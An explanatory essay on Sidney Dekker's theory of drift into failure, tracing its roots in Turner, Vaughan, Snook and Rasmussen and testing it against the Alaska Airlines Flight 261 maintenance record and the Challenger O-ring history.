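# Drift into Failure in Complex Organizations and in Organizations That Adopt AI

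## What Dekker means by drift into failure

Drift into failure is a theory of how large accidents happen in organizations that have rules, inspectors and competent staff. Sidney Dekker, a safety scientist at Griffith University in Australia, developed it from accidents in aviation and spaceflight and later applied it to finance. The theory belongs to safety science, the study of how people, machines and organizations cause or avoid accidents, and it draws heavily on sociology and complex systems theory.

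In hindsight, an investigator of the accidents Dekker studies can clearly see a safety margin shrink over years of decisions. The engineers, managers and regulators who made those decisions did not see it, although for some of them noticing it was their job. Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, attributed this to "normal work by normal people" in an organization that looked normal to everybody. Decisions that seem reckless or even immoral after the accident seemed like common sense at the time, much as people's own decisions do today.

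In an earlier paper, *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker defined drift as a slow, stepwise movement of an operation towards the edge of its safety envelope, the range of conditions within which a system is known to work safely. Scarcity and competition drive this movement through the many small trade-offs that staff and managers make every day.

The definition rests on a principle that safety researchers call local rationality, which holds that a decision made sense to the person who made it, given their goals, knowledge and attention at the time. Such a decision can still be a bad one, and a long series of them can lead an organization to disaster. The principle rules out explanations that stop at "they should have known", because the people who write them already know how things turned out.

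### The five features

Dekker attributes drift mainly to the conflict between operating safely and operating at all. Scarcity and competition create this conflict, because an organization has limited money, staff and time, and its rivals are trying to do the same job sooner or for less. A common example of the conflict is the choice between releasing a system and checking it once more.

Decrementalism, which Dekker mostly calls "incrementalism", is the erosion of a safety margin by small steps, each of which people judge against the previous step rather than the original standard. His standard example is an airline that repeatedly made small increases to the time between greasings of a part in the tail. Because nobody plans the sum of such steps, *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on risk engineering, distinguishes drift from the deliberate tactic of reaching an unpopular goal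 in steps too small to provoke resistance.

Sensitive dependence means that a small early choice or reclassification leads to large differences later. The people who make the change have a good local reason for it and see no wider consequence. At NASA, for example, staff came to treat foam strikes on the Space Shuttle as a maintenance issue instead of a flight-safety issue, which was one of tens of thousands of decisions.

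Unruly technology is Brian Wynne's term, from a 1988 article, for technology whose behaviour in use is less certain and less rule-governed than its public image suggests. Wynne described experts who make judgments in ambiguous situations and whose "rules follow evolving practices", whereas outsiders imagine them following clear rules. The Gaussian copula, a formula for pricing bundles of debt, looked elegant in isolation but behaved quite differently once a whole market relied on it.

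The protective structure consists of the regulators, certifiers, committees, auditors and internal rules meant to keep an operation safe. Dekker counts it among the contributors to drift, because the people in it face shortages and conflicting goals of their own, and their view of what is risky can slowly merge with the operator's. For example, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who mapped the conflicts behind several tanker and ferry accidents, reported in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that shipowners in the depressed market of the 1980s had influence over the classification societies, which certify ships.

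These five features overlap. Dekker treats sensitive dependence as one aspect of unruliness, and elsewhere in the same chapter he discusses it together with small steps under a single heading. He also writes only that the five "may characterize drift", so they describe what to look for in a case but are not a test of whether it counts as drift.

### Complicated systems and complex ones

Dekker uses complexity theory to explain why small, sensible changes can add up to something nobody intended. He draws mostly on Paul Cilliers, a philosopher at the University of Stellenbosch whose 1998 book lists the characteristics of complex systems. Dekker later wrote an article with Cilliers and the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr that relies on a distinction between "complicated" and "complex", which everyday English treats as near synonyms.

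A jet airliner standing in a hangar is complicated. Perhaps no single person understands all of its huge number of parts, but engineers can take it apart, put it back together and, in principle, describe it fully. It becomes part of a complex system when people start to fly it. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) lists some of the things that flying adds, including crews with different training and different command of the language, unequal ranks in the cockpit, fatigue, and procedures that have shifted in practice. None of these is in the engineering specification. Complexity therefore does not depend on intricate parts. In *What Can We Learn From a Theory of Complexity?*, Cilliers allowed that the elements can be simple, so long as there are many of them and they interact richly.

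Four characteristics from his list do most of the work in the theory of drift.

Complex systems are open, meaning that they exchange influences with their surroundings, and this makes it hard to say where they end. An airline's maintenance practice depends on fuel prices, labour markets and regulators' budgets, and an investigator has to decide how far to trace these influences. Complexity theory has no rule for making that decision, and Dekker acknowledges that where to place the frame depends on the observer and the question.

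Each person in a complex system knows only part of it. A mechanic, a scheduler or a regulator responds to the information they receive and cannot know the full effect of their response. To know how their actions would affect everything else, one person would have to hold all of the system's complexity in their head, and no one does. Local rationality follows almost directly, because people can reason only from the part of the system they see. This applies to directors and inspectors as much as to mechanics.

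A complex system's behavior also depends partly on its past. Dekker and colleagues illustrate this path dependence with Singapore Airlines Flight 006, whose crew tried to take off from a closed runway at Taipei. A critical taxiway light had burnt out, but Dekker and colleagues trace the causes further back. Taiwan was outside the United Nations because of its long conflict with China, so it was not bound by the international rules on airport design, which cover even the smallest lights and markings. The example also shows how far back an investigator can go once history counts as part of the explanation, and one may doubt that the Chinese civil war explains the accident in the same sense as the burnt-out light does.

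Finally, interactions are non-linear, so two changes that proved harmless separately may do damage together, and a very small change may have a very large effect. In a linear system, the response to two changes made together equals the sum of the responses to each alone (superposition, or f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)), so an engineer can test changes one at a time. In a non-linear system, a committee that approves each change on its own evidence learns little about their combined effect.

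Cilliers argued that an exact prediction needs a model containing every interaction in the system, because the interactions are non-linear and no smaller set of them can represent the whole system. He concluded that a theory of complexity cannot help anyone make accurate predictions in a particular situation. Dekker uses this theory, so his account has the same limit, which affects how far anyone can test the idea of drift.

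### What "emergent" claims and what it denies

An emergent property is a property of a whole system that arises from interactions among its parts and cannot be found in any part alone, just as a traffic jam cannot be found in any one car. Dekker and his co-authors hold that safety and accidents are both emergent properties. They argue that an accident can result from the interaction of components that are all working normally, in an organization where everyone follows the local rules and habits.

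Emergence can sound mysterious, so Dekker and colleagues are careful to say that the behaviour of the whole results only from the activities of the parts. Those activities depend on one another, on the environment and on the state of the whole, as when a driver brakes because there is a jam. Emergence therefore adds no extra force or substance, but an explanation of the whole has to include the relations between the parts as well as the parts themselves.

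Dekker and his two co-authors are arguing against a style of investigation they call Newtonian, in which the investigator takes the system apart, finds the part that failed and treats the failure as explained. After Trans World Airlines lost a Boeing 747 off New York in 1996, investigators spoke of searching for the "eureka part", the one broken component that would explain the crash. According to the article, they never found it. Investigators very often identify a person as the broken component. The article cites Holden's analysis of US aviation accidents between 1999 and 2006, in which investigators attributed 96 per cent of the cases in large part to the flight crew and named people as the sole cause in 81 per cent.

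The theory of drift requires emergence to mean only that an accident can happen without a broken part, and that finding a broken part leaves open the more interesting question of why an organization full of inspectors let it reach that state. Dekker sometimes comes close to claiming that no part broke, particularly when he treats any list of deficiencies as a relic of mechanical thinking. His best-known case contradicts that stronger claim, since the aircraft crashed because a jackscrew assembly in its tail failed. A list of deficiencies may still be correct, and, as he concedes, it gives the organization something to fix.

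### Turner, Vaughan and Snook

Before Dekker, the British sociologist Barry Turner had described accidents that develop over years. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three major disasters and found common features, including rigid beliefs within institutions, decoy problems that drew attention away from the real one, and neglect of complaints from outsiders. In his 1978 book, he called the period before a disaster its incubation.

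Turner asked what stops people from using the warnings they have. *Disaster Incubation*, an essay from the Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, repeats a summary of his answer in four parts: nobody has the information; somebody notes it but misses its importance; several people hold pieces that no one puts together; or the bad news doesn't reach senior managers. All four concern information. Turner said less about why risk should grow during incubation rather than stay the same, and a later article, *Drifting into failure* (2014), examines how it grows.

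The American sociologist Diane Vaughan partly explained this movement in her 1996 study of the Challenger launch decision. She used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how people come to accept a departure from a standard after it has repeatedly occurred without disaster. At NASA, the departure was damage to the O-ring seals of the booster rockets. As people normalize a deviation, the standard itself shifts, so engineers and managers no longer see the deviation as one and have nothing to report. Dekker's decrementalism rests on the same mechanism.

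In 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Scott Snook, a former military engineer, attributed the events leading up to the shootdown to practical drift, which he defined as "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". When a shortcut works, people repeat it, and the repetition makes it legitimate. Snook reports that each time he went into the evidence he was angry and looking for culprits, and each time he came out "sympathetic and unnerved", asking what could explain the deaths if nobody had done anything wrong.

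According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, the helicopter pilots had made an operational error, the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had partly failed, and the fighter pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi ones. Several things had therefore gone wrong by the written standard. Snook's finding makes sense if it refers to the working standard, since nothing anyone did that day stood out from what they and others usually did. He uses "drift" to mean the distance between these two standards.

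### Rasmussen's migration model

None of these three accounts explains why drift has a direction. If practice wandered from procedure at random, it would move towards safety about as often as towards danger. Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, proposed a reason in his 1997 article, and Dekker's first feature largely restates Rasmussen's model.

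Rasmussen pictures daily work as movement within a space enclosed by three boundaries. Instructions never cover every detail of a job, so people can choose how and when to do things, and they try out variations. He compares these small local changes to the Brownian movement of gas molecules.

| Boundary | What lies beyond it | Pressure away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic failure | The organization cannot pay its way | Managers push for efficiency |
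| Unacceptable workload | The staff cannot carry the work | Staff look for the way of least effort |
| Functionally acceptable performance | Loss of control, and possibly an accident | Safety campaigns, for as long as they last |

Everyone in the organization feels constant pressure to move work away from the first two boundaries, bankruptcy and exhaustion, and therefore towards the remaining one. This can happen without anyone wanting less safety. A manager who trims a cost and a mechanic who saves an hour are each moving away from a boundary they can see. Rasmussen wrote that the result will very likely be a systematic migration towards the boundary of acceptable performance. If crossing that boundary is irreversible, an accident may follow.

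Rasmussen drew his model without equations, but it resembles a random walk with drift. Suppose that each change in working practice moves an operation by a random amount, and that the average change is a small distance m towards a boundary at distance d. The operation will then reach the boundary after about d/m changes on average. Any single change may well move it away from the boundary, which is one reason why people inside the organization see variation and no trend. A safety campaign that halves m doubles the expected time, but the operation still reaches the boundary eventually. Rasmussen similarly held that such campaigns create a counter-pressure that works only while somebody keeps it up, so the struggle for a good safety culture never ends.

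Rasmussen's drawing also shows the boundary as people perceive it, which lies short of the real one. The strip between the two is the margin for error. Better brakes, for instance, could widen this margin, but Rasmussen expected people to adapt to such improvements and use up the extra margin. He preferred to make the real boundary visible and let people practise near it. This is difficult because, as the teaching page on risk engineering points out, the boundary of safe performance is fuzzy, it shifts when technology or the organization changes, and accidents are too rare to show where it is.

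Layers of protection make drift harder to notice. Hazardous plants rely on defence in depth, which means several independent safeguards against the same accident. When someone breaches one, the others hold and nothing visible happens, so nobody learns of the breach. Whether a shortcut is safe then depends on which other safeguards people elsewhere have already weakened. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay over time under steady cost pressure, an early version of Dekker's point about the protective structure.

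Rasmussen applied the idea to the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. In one branch of his accident diagram, the ship became less stable because a shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and passenger managers let too many people aboard. In the other, the company moved the ship to a route with a different berth, operations managers pushed to save time, and the crew changed how they docked and fell into unsafe habits. These people worked in separate departments and firms, at different times, and each was trying to save cost or time locally. None of them could judge the state of the defences as a whole. Once these conditions were in place, a single act was enough to trigger the accident. Rasmussen argued that if an extra precaution had prevented that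 act, another cause would very likely have triggered the accident at another time.

This last argument is the boldest in the article and the least secure, because nobody can rerun a ferry company's history to test it. To support the claim of migration itself, Rasmussen cites court reports on Zeebrugge, the chemical disasters at Flixborough and Bhopal, and Chernobyl. These cases are good evidence that migration can precede an accident, but because all four ended in catastrophe, they don't show how many organizations migrate just as far and then stop or turn back.

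### Feedback imbalance

The model explains what pushes an organization toward failure, but not why people whose job includes watching their own results fail to notice the drift. Dekker attributes this to a feedback imbalance. Cutting a safety margin brings quick, measurable gains, while the loss of safety is delayed and hard to see. A flight crew knows the same day that it arrived early, but not how much safety it gave up to do so. If the aircraft lands without trouble, the decision appears to have been safe.

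An invented example shows how weak that inference is. Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights a year, and a series of cost cuts raises the chance of a fatal accident tenfold, from one in ten million flights to one in a million. The savings appear in every quarterly account, but the chance of a year without a fatal accident falls only from 99 per cent to about 90 per cent. Even after five years at the higher risk, the airline will more likely than not have had no fatal accident.

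Dekker cites the organizational theorist Karl Weick to say that a good safety record may have little to do with the decisions people credit for it and much to do with chance variation in things they do not control. He also quotes the writer William Langewiesche, who held that Murphy's law is wrong because everything that can go wrong usually goes right, and people then draw the wrong conclusion. In an organization that drifts, managers and engineers take each uneventful period as evidence that the last reduction in the safety margin was safe. They then treat the reduced margin as normal and measure the next reduction from it.

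## How Alaska Airlines Flight 261's maintenance intervals grew

Dekker's standard example is the greasing schedule at Alaska Airlines. On 31 January 2000, the airline's Flight 261, a McDonnell Douglas MD-83 flying from Puerto Vallarta in Mexico to San Francisco and Seattle, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for almost three years. Its report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), contains dates and figures for nearly every change in the schedule, so readers can check Dekker's account step by step.

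### One screw and one nut

The MD-83's tailplane, the small horizontal wing on top of its fin, tilts on hinges near its rear edge. The pilots or the autopilot adjust the tilt to keep the aircraft balanced as its speed and weight change. A steel screw, the jackscrew, hangs from the front of the tailplane and passes down through a nut fixed to the fin. When an electric motor turns the screw, it moves up or down through the nut, raising or lowering the front of the tailplane. (Dekker mistakenly describes the nut as moving along the screw, but this does not affect his argument.) In normal flight the screw pulls on the nut with a force of 4,000 to 5,000 pounds, and the threads inside the nut carry all of it.

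The DC-8, an earlier Douglas airliner, had two jackscrews. For the DC-9 of 1965, from which the MD-80 family descends, Douglas used one and built spare strength into it. The screw and a tube inside it could each carry the load if the other broke. The nut had two spirals of thread, either of which could hold alone, and a new nut was over 15 times as strong as the design loads required. These reserves protect against breakage, but only while the nut has some thread left. The nut is made of softer metal than the screw so that it wears first, and both spirals rub against the same screw under the same grease. Douglas's fault analysis did not account for losing all the thread at once.

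A certification engineer from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, testified that nobody treated wear as a mode of failure when approving such a design. The FAA presumed that airlines would control wear through maintenance. In *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0*, Dekker (2011) sees the approval as an example of sensitive dependence, because the jackscrew counted as a "structure" in the 1960s and so escaped the safety analysis required of a "system", and later models inherited the approval. The same engineer said that a system analysis would also have left out wear, which weakens the example. Either way, the part's safety depended on two maintenance tasks, greasing the screw and nut and measuring their wear.

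On the last flight, the tailplane jammed about 12 minutes after take-off. The pilots flew on for more than two hours, at times pulling on the controls with up to 50 pounds of force. When the captain disconnected the autopilot to try the trim again, the tailplane moved and the aircraft dived some 7,000 feet before they regained control. The damage suggests that the screw had by then pulled up through the stripped nut, and that the tailplane was held only by a stop at the screw's lower end, which was meant to limit its travel. About ten minutes later, the tube inside the screw gave way, and the aircraft pitched down and rolled onto its back. Searchers recovered the screw from the sea floor with strips of the nut's thread wound around it.

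### The greasing interval

Airlines bundle maintenance tasks into packages, from the frequent A check to the much heavier C check. Alaska usually changed the greasing interval by changing a package.

| Date | Greasing interval (flight hours) | Ratio to previous interval | Ratio to 350 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 (Douglas's recommendation) | 300 to 350 | – | 1.0 |
| March 1985 | 700 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
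| March 1987 | 500 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| July 1988 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| December 1994 | 1,600 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| July 1996 | about 2,550 (8 months) | 1.6 | 7.3 |

The interval grew by a factor of 7.3 over the whole series, or 8.5 if the series starts at 300 hours, and no single step more than doubled it. Dekker leaves out the cut to 500 hours in 1987 and goes straight from 700 to 1,000. With the cut included, the series looks less like a steady increase and more like the pattern Rasmussen describes, in which variation has an overall direction.

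Alaska was only partly responsible for this growth. Well before 1996, Douglas's planning document for airlines had raised the recommended interval to 600 to 900 hours, so Alaska's 1985 interval of 700 hours was within the guidance at the time. The airline first exceeded that range in 1988. In 1991, after another carrier found a nut worn past its limit at 5,780 hours, McDonnell Douglas wrote to operators repeating its advice to grease every 600 hours. The NTSB confirmed that Alaska's maintenance department received the letter. Alaska was then greasing every 1,200 hours, and three years later it raised the interval to 1,600.

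In 1996 the manufacturer raised its recommended interval to 3,600 hours or 15 months. The people who approved Alaska's new interval of about 2,550 hours had this recommendation, the newest and most lenient, in front of them. By that standard the new interval was cautious, almost 30 per cent shorter than recommended, but it was also roughly three to four times the previous recommendation and more than seven times the original.

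### The wear check

Douglas at first expected the assembly to last 30,000 flight hours without wear inspections. Within about a year of the DC-9 entering service, airlines reported wear several times faster than predicted, and Douglas introduced the end-play check. In this check, mechanics use a special fixture to load the tailplane and measure how far the screw can move within the nut. They must replace the assembly if the screw moves more than 0.040 inch.

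| Date | Interval between end-play checks (flight hours) | Ratio to previous interval | Ratio to 3,600 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas's first recommendation | 3,600 | – | 1.0 |
| March 1985 | 5,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| July 1988 | about 6,400 (26 months) | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| April 1996 | about 9,550 (30 months) | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Dekker starts this series at 2,500 hours, which would make the total growth almost fourfold. According to the NTSB, 2,500 hours was the interval between C checks in 1985. Mechanics checked end play at every second C check, so Alaska's recorded series starts at 5,000 hours. By then the manufacturer had also changed its recommended interval, to 7,000 hours or 30 months, whichever came first (later 7,200 hours). Alaska's interval stayed within that recommendation until 1996.

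The interval exceeded the manufacturer's recommendation because Alaska changed the unit it was measured in. In 1988 the airline began to count the months between C checks and dropped the limit in flight hours, while it was also flying its aircraft more. The NTSB's figures imply about 246 hours a month in 1988 and 318 in 1996. Of the growth from 6,400 to 9,550 hours, the decision to go from 26 months to 30 accounts for a factor of 1.15, and the heavier flying accounts for a larger factor, 1.29, which no committee had voted on.

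The aircraft that crashed had its last end-play check in September 1997, at 17,699 hours. It had reached about 26,584 hours when it crashed, and its next check was due two months later. Under the manufacturer's limit of 7,200 hours, mechanics would have measured the nut again about five months before the accident.

### How each step passed

In April 1996 the airline supported its request for longer C-check intervals with a study of five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40. Staff reviewed every unscheduled defect that mechanics had found on those five during C checks. They judged two greasing tasks, on wing doors and elevator hinges, unsuitable for a longer interval and gave them shorter ones. The FAA approved the package about a month later.

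The work was not careless, but a review of past defects can only find trouble that the existing interval has already caused, and it compares the proposed interval with the current one. Nobody at this stage examined the end-play check separately or went back to the reasoning of the 1960s. The airline's formal rules also used the current interval as the baseline. Under a programme that the FAA authorized in 1995, Alaska could lengthen a check interval by up to 10 per cent without asking for approval, provided it had data to show on request. Every increase in the jackscrew intervals was larger than that, but eight successive increases of 10 per cent would more than double an interval, even though each would be a minor change.

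Safe operation did not expose the trend, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the chance of an accident is 0.1 per cent in the first period and each extension multiplies it by 1.5. The chance in period k is then 0.1% × 1.5^(k−1), which reaches 3.8 per cent in the tenth period, 38 times the initial risk. The probability that all ten periods pass without an accident, found by multiplying the chances of a safe outcome in each, is still about 89 per cent. It would be 99 per cent if the risk had never grown.

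The two figures are so close that a clean record is only weak evidence against growth. A manager who initially thought growth and no growth equally likely should still put the chance of growth at about 47 per cent after ten safe periods. If the extensions continue at the same pace, the probability of an accident in the next five periods is about 57 per cent.

The real risk at Alaska probably did not climb so smoothly. A longer greasing interval does limited harm if mechanics grease the part well each time, and airlines have extended many other intervals without an accident. But Dekker points out that a longer interval makes a missed greasing more serious. If a mechanic misses one, the nut goes 700 hours on old grease under a 350-hour schedule and about 5,100 hours under the 1996 schedule.

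### What incident reports miss

Mechanics measured the wear, but no rule required them to record a reading that was within the limit. Each compared the reading with the 0.040-inch limit rather than with the reading from two years before, so the airline could not tell how fast a particular nut was wearing. According to Dekker, even the manufacturer had shown no interest in the numbers.

Dekker argues more broadly that an organization that relies on incident reports has to decide what counts as an incident, and that this definition shifts as the organization drifts. In 1987, a jackscrew that had gone 1,000 hours without grease had missed a scheduled greasing. From July 1988, 1,000 hours was the scheduled interval, so there was nothing to report. (Dekker's own example is the end-play check, for which he gives a doubtful figure of 2,500 hours, but the greasing record supports the same point.)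 The working conditions also seemed normal to the mechanics. At San Francisco, they usually greased the tail in the evening, outdoors, sometimes in the rain, from the basket of a lift truck. Dekker concludes that in very safe industries accidents grow out of normal work rather than out of incidents, and he doubts that more incident reporting would make these industries much safer.

The last end-play check supports him in part. On 27 September 1997, at the airline's base in Oakland, a mechanic and an inspector measured the aircraft's end play at 0.040 inch, exactly the limit. They filled in a card for unscheduled defects, on which the inspector wrote that the nut should be replaced. He later explained that too little margin remained for the two years until the next check. The mechanic had never seen such wear, even on much older aircraft. The airline had no jackscrew assembly in stock, the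 card cited an engineering order for a different aircraft model, and the aircraft was due to leave on 30 September.

That day the lead mechanic on the night shift crossed out the replacement and ordered a new measurement. His crew repeated the check five times and got 0.033 inch each time, and the aircraft went back into service. He was applying the rule as written, and he told investigators that 0.040 was within limits, so "the discrepancy should have never existed." The new readings may have been too low. When the NTSB tested fixtures that Alaska had made, some read up to about 0.005 inch lower than Boeing's, although the airline maintains that Douglas made the one its mechanics used in 1997.

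Yet somebody had made a report, and there were others. In 1984 the manufacturer had told operators about three badly worn assemblies and blamed poor greasing, and its 1991 letter dealt with another. Dekker's argument holds for the growth of the interval, which nobody recorded as an incident, but not for the effects of poor greasing, which people had recorded several times. The case is closer to what Turner described, in which several people hold pieces of the warning and nobody puts them together.

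### The steering groups and the regulator

The jump to 3,600 hours in the manufacturer's guidance came from a process designed for safety. In 1968 an industry team called the Maintenance Steering Group wrote a method for deciding how to maintain the new Boeing 747. Later groups revised it for other aircraft, and the third version, MSG-3, dates from 1980. For each aircraft type, a committee of industry members with an FAA chairman uses the method to set the initial minimum maintenance requirements and submits them to the FAA for approval. The manufacturer then turns them into a planning document for the airlines.

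When the committee for the MD-80 applied MSG-3, it lengthened the interval for the whole C check and moved jackscrew greasing into that check. Its chairman testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported the change, but that the committee had not analysed each affected task. It also did not consider the existing recommendation to grease the jackscrew every 600 to 900 hours. The manufacturer's design engineers, who knew most about the thread, were not consulted and did not know about the new interval.

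Alaska's own programme was based on the older MSG-2, but the FAA let such airlines use intervals from MSG-3. In July 1996 Alaska cited the 3,600 hours to its FAA inspector to justify extending the interval to eight months, and he accepted it. Nobody had worked out that figure for the jackscrew, but the manufacturer, the industry and the regulator had each accepted it in turn. Dekker's claim that the protective structure contributed to the drift is well supported here, and the NTSB named the FAA's approval of both extensions among the contributing causes.

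Dekker's description of the regulator as content with what it saw is less well supported. In 1998 the FAA introduced a new inspection system that, by his account, left inspectors much less time for surveillance. A supervisor in the Seattle office warned in a 1999 memo that, with so few inspectors, surveillance of Alaska Airlines would shrink and the risk of an accident at the airline would rise. Dekker quotes the memo as a sign of normal pressure on resources, but it was also a clear warning about Alaska Airlines a year or less before the crash.

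Other inspectors were more favourable. The US Department of Defense surveys airlines before using them for its own transport, and in September 1998 its team noted that Alaska had struggled to finish some heavy checks on time that summer. But the team praised the airline's "strong oversight of all maintenance activities" and rated its maintenance management above the department's standards. In April 2000, after the crash, a special FAA team judged Alaska's quality control and quality assurance ineffective. Hindsight may have made that judgment harsher, but the FAA team also found C-check paperwork with missing signatures and unfinished work, which an inspector could identify without knowing about the crash.

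### Whether anyone broke the rules

Dekker writes of the interval extensions that "no rules were violated, no laws broken." This is nearly right for the intervals themselves. The regulator approved or accepted the ones that mattered, and an airline with its own approved maintenance programme does not have to follow the manufacturer's recommendations.

Mechanics may not have greased the jackscrew properly even at the extended intervals. The NTSB gave Alaska's insufficient greasing of the jackscrew as the probable cause of the crash. Its metallurgists found no fresh grease on the part of the screw that runs through the nut, only small dried flakes, and a hard, dry residue blocked the passage for pumping grease into the nut. According to the airline's records, a mechanic at San Francisco had greased the part in September 1999, four months before the crash. Asked how he could tell when he had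 put in enough grease, he answered, "I don't." He told investigators that the job took him about an hour, whereas Boeing estimated 4.5 person-hours.

One bad greasing may not have been enough to cause the failure. Dekker suggests that the part might have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. The greasing before the one at San Francisco took place at Oakland in January 1999, 4,177 flight hours before the crash. If Dekker's figure is correct, the greasings at Oakland and San Francisco were both either missed or useless, although the airline had records of both.

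The wear also suggests that even an interval of 2,550 hours need not have destroyed a nut that mechanics greased properly. A new thread is about 0.15 inch thick, and the NTSB measured 0.013 to 0.017 inch on the torn edges of the strips. Allowing for the wear already present in 1997, the nut lost very roughly 0.1 inch in its last 8,885 hours, about ten times the rate Douglas had found in tests of its improved screws. At the normal rate, it would have lost less than 0.01 inch over the same hours and stayed several times stronger than it needed to be.

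Boeing, which had merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, reached a similar conclusion in its *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission*. It blamed long operation without adequate grease and the airline's extended interval between wear checks. Boeing had an interest in that conclusion, because the longer greasing interval had come partly from the manufacturer's guidance.

Alaska also departed from the rules in other ways. In 1997 it switched to a different grease without the signatures and board approval that its procedures required, and two of its managers could not explain how the change had gone through. *NTSB rejects Alaska theory on crash of Flight 261* (The Seattle Times, 2002) reports that investigators ruled out the new grease as the cause, so this breach probably did no harm. A handover note from the September 1997 check records that staff had closed two items in the tail without quality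 assurance approval. The FAA's special team concluded that people at the airline were not following its procedures, and in June 2000 the FAA proposed to suspend Alaska's authority to do heavy maintenance. It dropped the proposal after accepting the airline's improvement plan.

A senior lead mechanic made a more serious accusation in October 1998, fifteen months before the crash, telling the FAA that staff at the Oakland base had falsified maintenance records. A federal grand jury investigated for three years, and in December 2001 prosecutors announced that they would not bring charges. That decision doesn't establish whether the records were falsified.

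A defender of the theory can accept most of this. If mechanics at Alaska ordinarily hurried the greasing, then this was practical drift in Snook's sense, a gap between procedure and practice that people at work no longer noticed. On that reading, two processes contributed to the nut's failure. Committees lengthened the maintenance intervals with everyone's approval, while the quality of the greasing declined without anyone having approved the change. Dekker describes the approved process very well but says much less about the unapproved one, which wore the thread away. After the crash, the FAA ordered all operators to grease the jackscrew every 650 hours, within the range that Douglas had recommended before 1996, and to measure its wear every 2,000 hours.

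## Challenger, Columbia and a technology whose limits were unknown

Alaska Airlines drifted away from an original greasing interval, but the engineers responsible for the Space Shuttle's booster rockets had less guidance. The design assumed that hot gas would never touch the seals. When gas burned some of them, the engineers had to work out how much burning was safe while the shuttle kept flying.

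Wynne's account of unruly technology, in which rules follow practice, fits this kind of work. He was arguing against the common belief that accidents happen when somebody breaks a clear rule. An investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident may find that the rule had already changed. Dekker also cites Weingart's 1991 remark that technical systems become models for themselves. Engineers can test one seal in a laboratory, but they have to fly a full-size rocket to see how the seal, the putty in front of it and the bending steel around it behave together, so each flight is partly an experiment.

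### How burnt seals became acceptable

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, traced the loss to failed seals in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster.

Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster motor from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each "field joint" between segments, and another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. At ignition, pressure would push the primary ring into the gap between the steel parts, with the secondary ring as a backup.

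Some engineers doubted the joint before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. The steel parts of the joint, which should have closed on the rings, bent apart by as much as 0.052 inch. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and in 1979 he drafted a second protest for his branch chief to sign. The Commission found no reply to it. Thiokol and Marshall also disagreed about how far the joint opened. In August 1985 they were still planning a "referee" test to settle the matter, and they had not finished it by Challenger's last flight.

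| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inch burned from a primary ring in a field joint | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Burns in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Calculated a maximum depth and accepted the risk |
| 51-C, January 1985 (53°F) | Soot past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat damage to a secondary ring | Judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
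| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inch gone from a primary nozzle ring, and 0.032 inch from the secondary | Imposed a "launch constraint" and waived it for each later flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 (75°F) | Burns in a nozzle joint and soot past rings in two field joints | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |

After 41-B, Thiokol believed that jets of hot gas coming through small holes in the putty were damaging the rings, and it calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch cut away still held a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch. The margin was only 0.005 inch, but engineers could now say that damage the design was not supposed to allow was within a limit. NASA's top-level review approved the next flight on that basis in March 1984.

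A safety check was making the damage more frequent. Before each flight, technicians pressurized the space between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Because the putty could hold the pressure and hide a bad ring, Thiokol and NASA raised the test pressure from 50 pounds per square inch to 100 and then 200, enough to blow through the putty. This left more holes in the putty through which hot gas could reach the rings. The Commission's table shows damage to field joints on one of the nine flights before the change to 200 pounds and on six of the fifteen after it, though its text puts the later share at over half. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then 88 as the test pressure increased. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, acknowledged that the check could cause holes. He made the defensible choice to accept some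 erosion in a ring he knew could seal rather than risk using one that might not seal at all.

The nozzle ring from 51-B had eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum of 0.090 inches. Mulloy explained that this limit applied only to a ring that had sealed, and that this one never had, because putty had hidden the fault during a 100-pound pressure check. The remedy was to raise the nozzle check to 200 pounds. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle, the analysis for the field joint should at least be suspect. He answered that the field joints were already checked at 200 pounds.

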